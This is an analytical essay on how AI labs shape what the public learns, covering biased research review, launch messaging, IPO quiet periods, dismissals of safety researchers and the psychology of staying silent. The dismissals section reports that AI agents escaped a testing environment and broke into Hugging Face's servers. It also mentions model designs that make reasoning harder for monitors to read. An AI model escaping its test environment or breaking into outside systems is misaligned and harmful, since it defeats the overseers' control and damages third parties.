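Suppose a lab's researchers finish twenty equally good studies of its models. Ten are favourable to the company and ten are unfavourable, so the true share of favourable results is 50%. Review passes nine of the favourable studies and four of the unfavourable ones. The public sees thirteen papers, and the favourable share is:

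9 ÷ (9 + 4) ≈ 69%

No reviewer has to act like a censor for this to happen. Suppose each draft needs five approvals, and each reviewer passes 98% of favourable drafts and 83% of unfavourable ones. Each of them is refusing only about one critical paper in six. But the refusals add up:

0.98^5 ≈ 90% of favourable drafts pass

0.83^5 ≈ 39% of unfavourable drafts pass

These are close to the pass rates in the example. A lab that adds approvals, as DeepMind reportedly did, can therefore skew its record further even if each reviewer stays as lenient as before.

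A reader who knows the pass rates can undo the tilt by dividing each group of published papers by its own rate:

9 ÷ 0.9 = 10 favourable studies

4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 unfavourable studies

The reader has recovered the true share of favourable studies, 50%, using only the ratio of the two pass rates. Favourable studies were 2.25 times as likely to pass review, and favourable papers outnumber unfavourable ones by 2.25 to 1, so review accounts for the entire published imbalance.

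Real readers have to guess the ratio, and their estimate of the true favourable share depends heavily on that guess. A reader who thinks that 60% of unfavourable studies pass will estimate the share at 60%, while a more suspicious reader who guesses 20% will estimate it at 33%, even though both see the same thirteen published papers. Distrust can therefore mislead a reader as much as trust does, and a lab whose review is fair has no easy way to show it.

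The correction in this example assumes that all twenty studies were equally good. A lab might say that it refused more unfavourable studies because more of them were weak, much as Dean said of Gebru's paper. If so, a reader who adds the refused studies back in gives weight to bad research. A better correction would use the pass rates for favourable and unfavourable studies of the same quality, but an outsider would have to read the refused drafts to work those out.

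Edits and delays also bias the public record, and pass rates do not measure either. If reviewers soften two of the four unfavourable papers so much that readers take them for good news, the apparent favourable share rises from 69% to 85%. Now suppose that a lab finishes one favourable and one unfavourable study a month and blocks neither, but holds each unfavourable one for six months. After a year the public has twelve favourable papers and six unfavourable ones, a favourable share of 67%. After five years the figures are 60 and 54, or 53%. Delay therefore distorts the record on a new question much more than on an old one. AI labs replace their models within months, so a critical paper may come out when the model it describes is no longer on sale.

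A lab could help readers by reporting each year how many papers it reviewed, changed, delayed and refused, ideally with an independent person judging which were unfavourable to the lab. But even complete figures would leave out studies that researchers never proposed.

Suppose there were ten favourable and sixteen unfavourable studies worth doing, but researchers dropped six of the unfavourable ones because they expected trouble. The other twenty went to review, where nine of the ten favourable papers and four of the ten unfavourable ones passed. A reader who saw the thirteen published papers and knew both pass rates would estimate that 50% of the studies were favourable, when the true share was 10 out of 26, or 38%. The company couldn't correct the estimate either, because it would have no record of the six dropped studies. It could ask its researchers what they had dropped, but people forget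 ideas they gave up early, and some will have avoided a whole subject without ever having a particular study in mind.

Strict review can even improve a lab's official pass rate for unfavourable studies. If researchers learn which four of the original ten unfavourable studies will pass and submit only those, the pass rate will be 100%, and the lab can truthfully say that it has never refused an unfavourable study. A reader who corrects for the official pass rates will then estimate ten favourable studies and four unfavourable ones, a favourable share of 71%. That is further from the truth than the 69% the reader would get by taking the published papers at face value.

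## Coordinated messaging around model releases

Message discipline probably matters most on the day a lab launches a new model, because the audience is large and outsiders have had little time to test the model.

### From test results to talking points

AI labs don't publish their launch plans, but technology companies tend to follow a similar routine. Suppose a lab is about to release a model that solves 80% of the problems in a coding test and falsely claims to have finished the job 5% of the time. The product team lists the new features, researchers supply the figures, and communications staff write a blog post that leads with the 80% score. Lawyers and executives approve it. The false-claim rate goes into the system card, a long technical document about the model's tests and risks that few customers read.

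Communications staff then condense the post into a page of talking points and draft answers to awkward questions. If a journalist asks about false claims, the approved answer might be "it's our most reliable model yet", which could be true and still leave out the 5%. Only a few approved spokespeople give these answers in interviews. Some journalists get the material early under an embargo, a promise not to publish before an agreed hour. This gives them time to read the system card, but it also means they write their first stories before most independent researchers have tried the model.

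Staff post about the launch too. Some have worked on the model for a year and post without being asked because they are proud of it. Others may copy a line that a colleague has circulated. A reader who sees thirty enthusiastic posts in an hour can't tell which ones were coordinated.

Outsiders can sometimes spot a prepared answer because the company uses it twice. OpenAI used the phrase "rigorous debate" in its reply to the open letter of June 2024 and again two months later, in its reply to Daniel Kokotajlo's complaint about limits on risk research. Two of Anthropic's replies in 2026 were less alike in wording, but both mentioned AI's benefits alongside its risks or safety. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, he accused the company of racing towards superintelligence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson's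 response that AI would bring "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". In November, former employees said that Anthropic had struggled to hold on to its safety culture as it grew. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports a spokesperson's reply that the company puts safety at the centre "while maximizing the benefits for humanity".

The repeated sentences would fit almost any question about safety, as one would expect if somebody wrote them in advance. The repetition alone is weak evidence of this, since people often repeat what they believe.

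### OpenAI's communications strategy after GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing text, and held back the full version because of the risk of misuse. It released larger versions in stages until November. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention.

In *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World* (2020), Karen Hao, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, described what OpenAI concluded from the criticism. In an internal communications strategy, the company reasoned that it could influence governments only if people saw it as the most trusted source on AI, and that it needed the support of machine-learning researchers to earn that reputation and amplify its message. It therefore planned to treat those researchers as an audience for its communications and adjust its tone to avoid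 antagonising them unintentionally.

Much of this is ordinary, since organisations that have annoyed their peers usually soften their tone, and a calmer tone may also have been more accurate. The plan to antagonise people only on purpose is more revealing, because it treats tone as something OpenAI could choose separately from its findings. A researcher who noticed friendlier announcements could not have known whether OpenAI had changed its view of the danger or only its tone.

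Hao's article is good evidence that the strategy existed, but weaker evidence that staff followed it. In the passage Slashdot quotes, employees' accounts suggested to Hao that the company was obsessed with secrecy, its image and its employees' loyalty, which is consistent with staff following the strategy. But unhappy employees may have been more willing to talk to her than contented ones.

### The case for a quiet launch

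OpenAI treated its messaging as a safety matter in the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), which it published with the model that March. It worried about "acceleration risk", the danger that a launch would push rival labs to hurry and lower their safety standards. It recruited expert forecasters to predict how changes to the launch would affect this risk. They expected that either waiting another six months or using a quieter communications strategy than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 would reduce it.

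A lab that worries about racing has an honest reason to ask its employees not to boast about a new model. A heavily promoted launch attracts customers and investors. Managers at other labs see this and bring their own releases forward, and testing is one of the easier things to cut short. A quieter launch reduces this pressure, but only if the whole staff keeps to it, since one excited post from a well-known researcher could attract just as much attention.

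There is little evidence that quieter launches slow rivals. OpenAI did not estimate how large the effect would be, and nobody can test its forecast because GPT-4 launched only once. The company also conceded that recent releases had shown the limits of a quiet strategy, particularly for new abilities that people can easily try. For example, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT in November 2022 as a research preview, and its users publicized it.

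A quiet strategy also has a downside for the public. If a lab plays down what its model can do, it plays down what criminals could do with the model, so a bank that might have prepared for better phishing emails gets less warning.

### Two people who departed from the message

Helen Toner was a member of OpenAI's board when she co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, a paper published in October 2023 by the Georgetown University research centre where she worked. The paper is about how governments and companies can make their intentions believable, for instance by making a sacrifice that an insincere speaker would avoid. Its examples included model launches. According to The Decoder, it criticised the hype ChatGPT had generated and praised Anthropic for delaying its chatbot, Claude, so as not to add to the hype.

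Altman met Toner and reprimanded her over the paper. He said she had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating it, according to Futurism's summary of the *New York Times* report. His concern was reasonable, because a regulator might give extra weight to criticism of a company from one of its own directors. But the board's job was to oversee OpenAI, and a director who has to support every launch in public will find that hard to do well.

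Axios (2023) noted reports that the paper was one source of tension before the board dismissed Altman that November. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. Toner said in an interview reported by Fortune (2024) that the paper brought the conflict to a head, but that the directors had already stopped believing Altman after years of other problems. The episode is therefore better evidence that Altman saw the paper as a danger to the company at a sensitive time than that Toner lost her seat for comparing two launches.

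In February 2025, days before Elon Musk's AI company xAI launched its Grok 3 model, xAI employee Benjamin De Kraker posted a personal ranking of the best AI models for writing code. TechIssuesToday reports that he labelled it as his opinion and put three OpenAI models ahead of Grok 3, which he marked "expected, tbd". By his account, xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, and he resigned.

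According to De Kraker, the company's reason was that even writing "Grok 3 – TBD" revealed confidential information. Futurism's *Poster's Paradise* notes that Musk had announced the model on the same site more than a month earlier. Musk seemed surprised and called the affair "weird", according to Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced*. If he was surprised, the demand may have come from a manager who was stricter about the launch than Musk was.

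Most of this account comes from De Kraker, and xAI does not appear to have published its own. xAI could have made the better argument that readers would assume an employee who ranks an unreleased model has seen its test results, so a lab might reasonably want no rankings from staff before a launch, flattering or not. It is hard to believe that xAI would have threatened to dismiss him for ranking Grok 3 first, though nobody outside the company can know.

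### Limits before a share offering

A lab that plans to sell shares to the public has a legal reason to control what it says. US securities law restricts how a company may promote its shares, and it defines an offer broadly enough to include publicity that prepares investors to buy. Lawyers call these restrictions the quiet period. Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained* describes three phases, with the restrictions loosening over time. Its writer spent 13 years at investment banks but is not a lawyer, and has money in Anthropic.

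| Phase | When it applied to Anthropic | What the company could say |
|---|---|---|
| Before the public filing | Until 26 October 2026 | No offers, written or spoken, but ordinary factual news about the business |
| From the filing to the listing | 26 October to 19 November | Spoken offers, and a preliminary prospectus describing its finances and risks |
| After the listing | For 25 days, until about 14 December | More, though buyers must still receive a prospectus; normal disclosure rules then take over |

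Anthropic's announcement of 1 June is a good example of a message written for lawyers. Anthropic (2026) said that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing, that it had not set a price or number of shares, and that the announcement was not an offer. In August the company disclosed annualized revenue of more than $65 billion. Financial Samurai notes that this disclosure gave no forecast and did not mention the offering.

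The effect on staff is less clear. According to Financial Samurai, the restrictions bind only the company and the banks selling its shares. A cautious lawyer might still fear that a regulator would treat an engineer's enthusiastic post as company publicity, and the simplest precaution is to ask everyone to say nothing. No such instruction from Anthropic or OpenAI seems to have become public.

Anthropic's conduct suggests that the quiet period still allowed plenty of public discussion of AI's dangers. Within days of its confidential filing, the company called for AI development to slow down, as Hof (2026) noted in *After filing for its IPO, Anthropic says AI should slow down*. Coxon resigned on 8 September, and the next day Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with him. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*, observers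 then expected the prospectus within three weeks, so Hubinger spoke during the strictest phase of the quiet period. However, he is senior and well known, and a junior engineer might have read the same rules as a reason to keep quiet.

Securities law is meant to stop companies from talking up their shares, so in principle it should restrict worried researchers less than excited ones. But a statement like "our next model will replace most programmers" is both a warning to programmers and a sales forecast to investors, so a lawyer who deletes it to avoid hype also deletes the warning.

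Anthropic's prospectus is an extreme case of coordinated messaging, since the whole company speaks through a single text that lawyers have checked. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also listed chief executive Dario Amodei's reputation as a risk. It listed its executives' public statements as another, because the statements had drawn criticism from powerful politicians, but *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep speaking about AI policy.

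Readers disagree about how to interpret such a text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played down the danger and tried to sound like a normal company. Financial Samurai had advised investors in advance to discount the frightening parts of any prospectus, because lawyers put them there. The wording alone doesn't show whether Anthropic's leaders are more worried than the text suggests, as Mowshowitz's view implies, or possibly less worried, as Financial Samurai's does.

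OpenAI is at an earlier stage. It filed confidentially in June (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*) and now plans to list in 2027, so its strictest phase may last longer than Anthropic's did. In a memo reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made "time-discounted revenue" the company's main goal. An employee who has read that memo can guess how managers would receive a post that put customers off, even without any instruction about speech.

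The pressure may continue after a company goes public. Anthropic was worth about $1 trillion in late November, so a 1% fall in its share price costs shareholders $10 billion. Some of those shareholders are employees, and insiders usually cannot sell for the first 90 to 180 days after a listing. An employee who criticizes the company during that period could reduce the value of colleagues' savings before they can sell.

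### When readers can't tell agreement from instruction

The strongest argument for coordinated messaging is accuracy. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems set by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had only found solutions other people had already published. Weil deleted the post. A colleague who knew the subject could probably have caught the mistake in a few minutes.

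Avoiding errors, obeying securities law and discouraging a race are good reasons to check figures and to ban forecasts and boasting. They are much weaker reasons to make employees express the same opinion of the model, which makes their praise less useful to everyone else.

Suppose five researchers each post that their lab tested a new model well. Left to themselves, each would post this with a 90% chance if it were true. If it were false the chance would still be 60%, because people are loyal to their own work. Each post is then 1.5 times as likely if the testing was good. If the five decide independently, the posts together are this many times as likely:

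1.5^5 ≈ 7.6

A reader who began with an open mind, at 50%, should now be about 88% confident in the testing.

Now suppose the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the communications team asked all five to post, and that they would have agreed whatever the truth. The chance of seeing all five posts is:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9^5 ≈ 0.80 if the testing was good

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6^5 ≈ 0.54 if it was poor

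The posts are now only about 1.5 times as likely if the testing was good as if it was bad, so the reader's confidence rises from 50% to just 60%. Five posts now provide about as much evidence as one post from somebody the reader knows is free to speak. The reader's suspicion is enough to cause this, even if the lab never asked anyone to post. A lab that did test its model well also loses out, because readers can't tell its researchers' sincere praise from praise on request.

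For years after a lab punishes one employee, readers may be more suspicious when others praise its models. After De Kraker's resignation, a reader has little reason to trust an xAI employee who ranks Grok first, even if the employee means it.

A lab could limit the damage by checking facts in staff posts while stating publicly that employees may give their own opinion of a release. It could also ask employees to say when they are posting at its request. Readers would be right to doubt that employees can speak freely until one of them has said something unwelcome to the company. Hubinger criticised Anthropic in public while he worked there, by agreeing with Coxon, and this probably made praise from its other researchers a little more believable.

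## Dismissals, informal penalties and open dissent

In 2024 Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI and gone on to METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote publicly about what stops people from criticising labs. She had signed OpenAI's exit agreement, but as far as she could recall, fear of losing money had never affected her decisions. She thought other pressures did more to deter criticism, including some that no contract mentions.

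### Barnes's account

Barnes wrote that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticism of labs with more than a few people they trusted. Two reasons were confidentiality and the labs' informal power. A lab can lose interest in joint research with a critic, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against them, or lie to other employees about their conduct. It can also dismiss the critic's colleagues or make their lives harder. A third reason was that many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

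A nondisparagement clause binds only the person who signed it, but a lab can informally punish an outside critic who signed nothing by retaliating against the critic's friends on staff. This can deter some people who would risk their own job but not a colleague's. Informal retaliation is also hard to prove, since a lab that stops answering someone's emails may just be busy.

Some people would keep quiet to stay neutral even if every lab welcomed criticism. If an evaluator attacks OpenAI in public, readers may take that evaluator's next test of an OpenAI model less seriously. It would therefore be unfair to blame the labs for all of the silence.

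Barnes's case is weak evidence about how much money matters to researchers. In 2021 she made a binding pledge to donate 80% of her OpenAI equity, and by 2024 she had sold all of it to avoid a conflict of interest with her work at METR. A researcher who was counting on $2 million might have felt differently. She also depended on labs for access to their models, so she probably had more reason than most engineers to worry about their informal power, but she gave no example of a lab using it. A dispute at OpenAI two years later, which involved METR, may be one.

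### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. OpenAI let the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. A third member of the safety staff, Jasmine Wang, co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

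On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three. The company said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*). A week later the three replied in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each posted a separate account.

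| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the policies for the investigation |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any; he removed sensitive details and checked with his managers |
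| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

Korbak said that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally and without details, before a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Balesni had been trying to get several labs to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Monitors rely partly on reading the text in which a model works through a problem, and some new designs could make that reasoning harder to read. In their published letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni point out that nobody can negotiate such a commitment without talking extensively with outsiders. They add that Balesni had discussed the work with board members and top executives and understood that senior people supported it.

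OpenAI defended itself on 9 October, saying that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports the company's most direct denial, that it has never dismissed an employee "for raising concerns". OpenAI also claimed that the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers had disclosed. It praised their work and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

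Much of this is compatible with the researchers' accounts, because Korbak could have seen a message to METR as ordinary work while OpenAI saw the same message as mishandled information. The accounts differ on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the letter says the investigation was unprecedented and the company was making up policy for it as it went along. If the letter is right about that, Korbak could have broken a rule without any way of knowing it.

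Wang's case is different because everyone knows not to read an executive's email. One accidental click, reported at once, would be a very weak reason to dismiss somebody. Either OpenAI treated her harshly or it knows of something she has not mentioned. The company told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

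OpenAI also told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. That is hard to reconcile with Korbak's statement that METR was the only reason he heard. He may have left something out, or OpenAI may have withheld some of its reasons when it dismissed him.

### What OpenAI and METR have not disclosed

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which policy they broke. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, notes that the company gave little explanation beyond its need for "a high degree of trust".

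According to the letter, one of the rumours in circulation concerned a board-level memo that somebody had shared, and OpenAI never raised it with the three. They also denied leaking the information behind a September article in The Information about a technique said to make OpenAI's newest models harder to monitor. They argued that they had no motive because the article undermined their own work on limiting such designs.

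OpenAI may have good reasons to say little. The details could be sensitive, and employers rarely discuss dismissals, partly because a former employee may sue. But Balesni asked the company to write to the three directly, which would have revealed nothing to the public. He predicted that it would not do so, "because our firing was pretextual".

METR should know what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment on the dismissals. Any of the pressures Barnes described could explain this. METR may owe OpenAI confidentiality, it needs the company's cooperation for future investigations, and it wants people to see it as neutral. It may also have thought that it should stay out of a dispute between a company and its former staff.

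### Two earlier disputes at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in early January 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company's reason was alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned ChatGPT mode for adult conversations and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation.

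OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. That June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the leak was a document of his own ideas about safety, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing a sensitive detail. He also said that OpenAI had earlier given him a formal warning for sending board members a memo that criticised its security. OpenAI replied that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal, and disagreed with his description of its security.

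OpenAI fired each of these people after they had raised concerns, but the timing is weak evidence of retaliation. Safety staff object to things as part of their job, so almost any dismissal among them will come after an objection. The timing doesn't rule out retaliation either, because a manager who wanted to retaliate could wait for the employee to break some other rule. OpenAI's own policy forbids retaliation, and whistleblower laws forbid some forms of it, but an employee who relies on either has to show why the company really acted.

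Aschenbrenner and Balesni gave similar defences, two and a half years apart. Both said they had removed sensitive material before sharing anything and that consulting outsiders was normal at OpenAI. If they are right about what was normal, OpenAI had plenty of time after the first dispute to write down what staff could share with outside researchers.

### How an unclear line silences people

Korbak and colleagues argued in their letter that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is". Having to guess can silence people more than a strict rule would.

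Suppose everything an employee might tell outsiders has a sensitivity score from 0, for the canteen menu, to 100, for a copy of the lab's model. Under a clear rule, the lab dismisses anyone who shares something above 60. An employee who knows the rule can safely share anything up to 60.

Now suppose that there is no written rule, and that the lab dismisses a colleague without explaining what the colleague shared. The employee concludes that the line could be anywhere between 20 and 100, with every point equally likely. The average guess is still 60. But the chance that something with a score of *x* is over the line is:

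(*x* − 20) ÷ 80

If the employee will accept a 5% risk of dismissal, the most sensitive thing they will share has a score of:

20 + 0.05 × 80 = 24

The employee now stops at 24 instead of 60, although their average guess about the line hasn't changed. Even a much stricter written rule, with the line at 40, would let them say more. To say as much under the vague rule, they would have to accept a 25% risk of dismissal.

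The dismissal does this damage mainly because nobody explained it. If the lab announced that the colleague had shared something with a score of 90, the employee would learn only that the threshold is below 90, which most people would have assumed anyway.

The scores are invented, and the example leaves out the obvious remedy of asking a manager before sharing anything. Balesni says he did check with his managers. If so, his colleagues have less reason to think asking will protect them. This probably affects careful employees most, because someone who leaks anonymously to a journalist already expects to be fired if caught and doesn't much care exactly what is allowed.

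A lab could reply that it can't write a rule for every situation, and that a precise rule invites people to go right up to its limit. The first point is fair for the Hugging Face investigation, since no company could have had a policy ready for it. But a lab can respond to a new situation with a warning first, which shows staff what the limit is without anyone losing a job. The three mention no earlier warning in their letter. OpenAI's claim of repeated violations makes it more important to know whether there was one.

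It is uncertain how many people at OpenAI became quieter. The claim comes from three former employees, who had an obvious interest in showing that their dismissal did harm. They may well have heard it from former colleagues, but frightened employees are the least likely to confirm it in public. OpenAI told NPR that it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including that it set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Publishing such a rule would be better evidence of its agreement than the statement to NPR.

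### Dissent that labs have tolerated

Employees have also said alarming things about AI under their own names, sometimes with their employer's approval. In July 2026, a week after the Hugging Face attack became public, staff at several labs published the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow that process. The petition had 1,134 signatures on its first day and later reached 1,171. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 signatories who worked at OpenAI, about a third of the total.

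As Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the petition did not ask any lab to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed it, and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. An ordinary employee took little risk by signing. There may even have been some pressure to agree, since a researcher who thought the petition was mistaken would have been disagreeing with the company's leadership.

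Some signatories wrote personal comments that were harsher than the petition. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that nobody involved was willing to stop alone. His comment applies to his own employer, though he did not name OpenAI or criticise any particular decision.

Meta is a better test of tolerance, because its chief executive disagreed. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg published his opposition to this approach on the day of the petition, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising control was more dangerous. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, had both signed. Their signatures show that senior people at Meta were willing to contradict Zuckerberg in public, at least on government policy, though a junior engineer can't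 safely assume the same freedom.

That September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). He considered current models low-risk but worried about superintelligence that might emerge once AI could improve itself.

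His estimate of extinction risk got the headlines, but another of his remarks was more critical of his employer. TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* (2026) reports his view that Anthropic took the risk seriously but had not solved the problem of aligning superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to do so. The remark was probably unwelcome at a company that markets itself on safety, especially coming from the person who leads much of that work.

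### Who can criticise what

These cases suggest that labs tolerate warnings about AI in general more readily than complaints about a particular product or decision. The petition was about the whole industry. Hubinger criticised Anthropic's progress on a problem that no lab had solved, and Anthropic itself tells investors that AI could be catastrophic. By contrast, Beiermeister had objected to a planned ChatGPT feature, and De Kraker, who says xAI threatened to dismiss him, had only ranked an unreleased model below its rivals.

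A policy of welcoming every opinion but strictly protecting secrets would also explain most of these cases. Gao and Hubinger gave opinions that needed no confidential documents, whereas OpenAI accused Korbak, Balesni and Aschenbrenner of mishandling information. Telling the two explanations apart would require cases in which employees used only public facts to criticise a specific decision by their own lab.

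Such criticism often accompanies a resignation. In February 2026, the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation in a *New York Times* article about the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued that advertising would give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules", as quoted by Tech Brew, an argument that required no confidential information. She may have left because she thought OpenAI would punish her for the criticism, or because she no longer wanted to work there. Other researchers have resigned because of limits on what they could publish.

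Rank probably matters too. Dismissing Hubinger just after Coxon's resignation would have been terrible publicity for Anthropic, and few people could replace him. The 394 signatories at OpenAI were safe partly because there were so many of them. A tester in their second year has neither kind of protection. But seniority did not save Beiermeister's job, and the three researchers dismissed in October were fairly well known. Wang had coined the word "pacing", which the petition made popular, and OpenAI had endorsed that petition about two months before dismissing her. The endorsement makes it less likely that OpenAI objected to her opinions about the speed of AI development, but it is weak evidence about whether the company objected to how she and her colleagues worked with outsiders.

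Barnes favoured a proposal that would protect the kind of criticism missing from these examples. A lab would mark certain public promises as "underlined statements". Any employee could anonymously add a caveat or contradiction, and the lab would have to display it beside the promise. She suggested starting with promises to pause development when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. A junior tester could then write "we have already passed this level" without needing to be famous or resign first. The lab would still choose which promises to underline, and it might avoid the ones its staff were most likely to contradict.

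## How staying silent can change the silent person's beliefs

A researcher who thinks the lab rushed its safety tests but never says so in public may still believe it five years later, or may gradually stop believing it. Psychologists have studied several ways that keeping quiet can change what people believe or remember, and a few ways that it can strengthen a belief. Their subjects were mostly students, paid volunteers and, in one famous experiment, preschool children, so some of the results may not apply to AI labs.

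### When silence needs an excuse

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when two of their thoughts clash, and they can reduce it by changing one of the thoughts. A researcher who thinks "the tests were rushed" and "I said nothing" can't undo the past silence, but can decide that the tests were not so bad.

People with a good excuse for staying silent don't need to change their beliefs to justify it. Someone who would have lost $2 million by speaking knows why they kept quiet. Someone who kept quiet because a friendly manager looked uncomfortable has a weaker excuse, and may find it easier to change their opinion of the tests. Psychologists call this insufficient deterrence, because a threat just strong enough to deter people gives them too little reason for having obeyed it.

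Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, expressed the theory as a rough formula. Let *D* be the total weight of a person's thoughts that clash with what they did, and *C* the weight of those that support it. Dissonance then depends on:

*D* ÷ (*D* + *C*)

Suppose the researcher's worry about the tests has a weight of 10. If a severe threat adds a weight of 90 to the reasons for silence, dissonance is 10 ÷ 100, or 0.1. If a mild threat adds only 10, dissonance is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. Festinger and Carlsmith concluded that dissonance is greatest when a threat is just strong enough to work. If the threat were weaker, the researcher would speak and have no silence to justify.

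*Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior* (Aronson and Carlsmith, 1963) is the classic test of this idea, conducted with 22 children of about four at Harvard's preschool. An experimenter ranked each child's preferences among five toys by offering them two at a time. He then put the child's second favourite on a table, forbade the child to play with it, and left the room for ten minutes. In the mild version, he said he would be annoyed if the child played with it. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, take all his toys home and never come back. Each child went through both versions, about 45 days apart, and no child played with the forbidden toy in either. Afterwards, the children ranked the toys again.

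| What the experimenter did | Liked the toy more | No change | Liked it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat (22 children) | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat (22 children) | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Took the toy away without a threat (11 children) | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The severe threat seems to have had no effect on how much the children liked the toy, while the mild threat made them like it less. After the severe threat, 64% of the children liked the toy more than before (second row), but the share was the same when the experimenter took the toy with him (last row). Children in both groups may have come to like it more because they had grown bored with the other four toys.

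The study was small, and the experimenter who made the threats also ran the second ranking, so he could have influenced the children without meaning to. It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. After 45 days, five of the eleven children who had first received the mild threat still liked the toy less, compared with two of the eleven who had first received the severe one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other psychologists got similar results with children over the next decade, but no large modern replication seems to exist.

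More recent experiments with adults are closer to a researcher's situation because they were about failing to speak. *Endorsing negative intergroup attitudes to justify failure to confront prejudice* (Szekeres, Halperin and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies with 1,003 people in Hungary and the United States. Participants witnessed prejudice against a minority, such as Roma in Hungary or Muslims in the United States. In the first three studies, people who had a chance to object but didn't came away with more negative attitudes to the minority than they had held before. Their attitudes were also more negative than those of people who witnessed the same incident with no chance to object, so merely hearing the prejudice doesn't explain the change.

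PsyPost's *Bystander inaction breeds prejudice* (2023) adds that the least prejudiced people shifted most, which fits the theory because they had the most to justify. Part of that pattern could be statistical, since people with unusually low scores on one test tend to score higher on the next. The participants also chose whether to speak, so the silent ones may already have differed from the comparison groups. Still, this is the best evidence that silence under light pressure can change an adult's opinion. It doesn't show that heavy pressure would have changed it less, because nobody threatened the participants.

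The largest experiment on whether pressure matters found little sign of the difference that cognitive dissonance theory predicts. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 people at 39 labs in 19 countries. Students wrote arguments for a policy they disliked, usually higher tuition fees. Experimenters told some of them to write and reminded others that they were free to refuse. According to the theory, those told to write should have changed their minds less, because the instruction gave them a better excuse for what they wrote. Their support for the policy rose by 0.97 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 1.00 among those free to refuse and 0.47 among students who wrote about something else.

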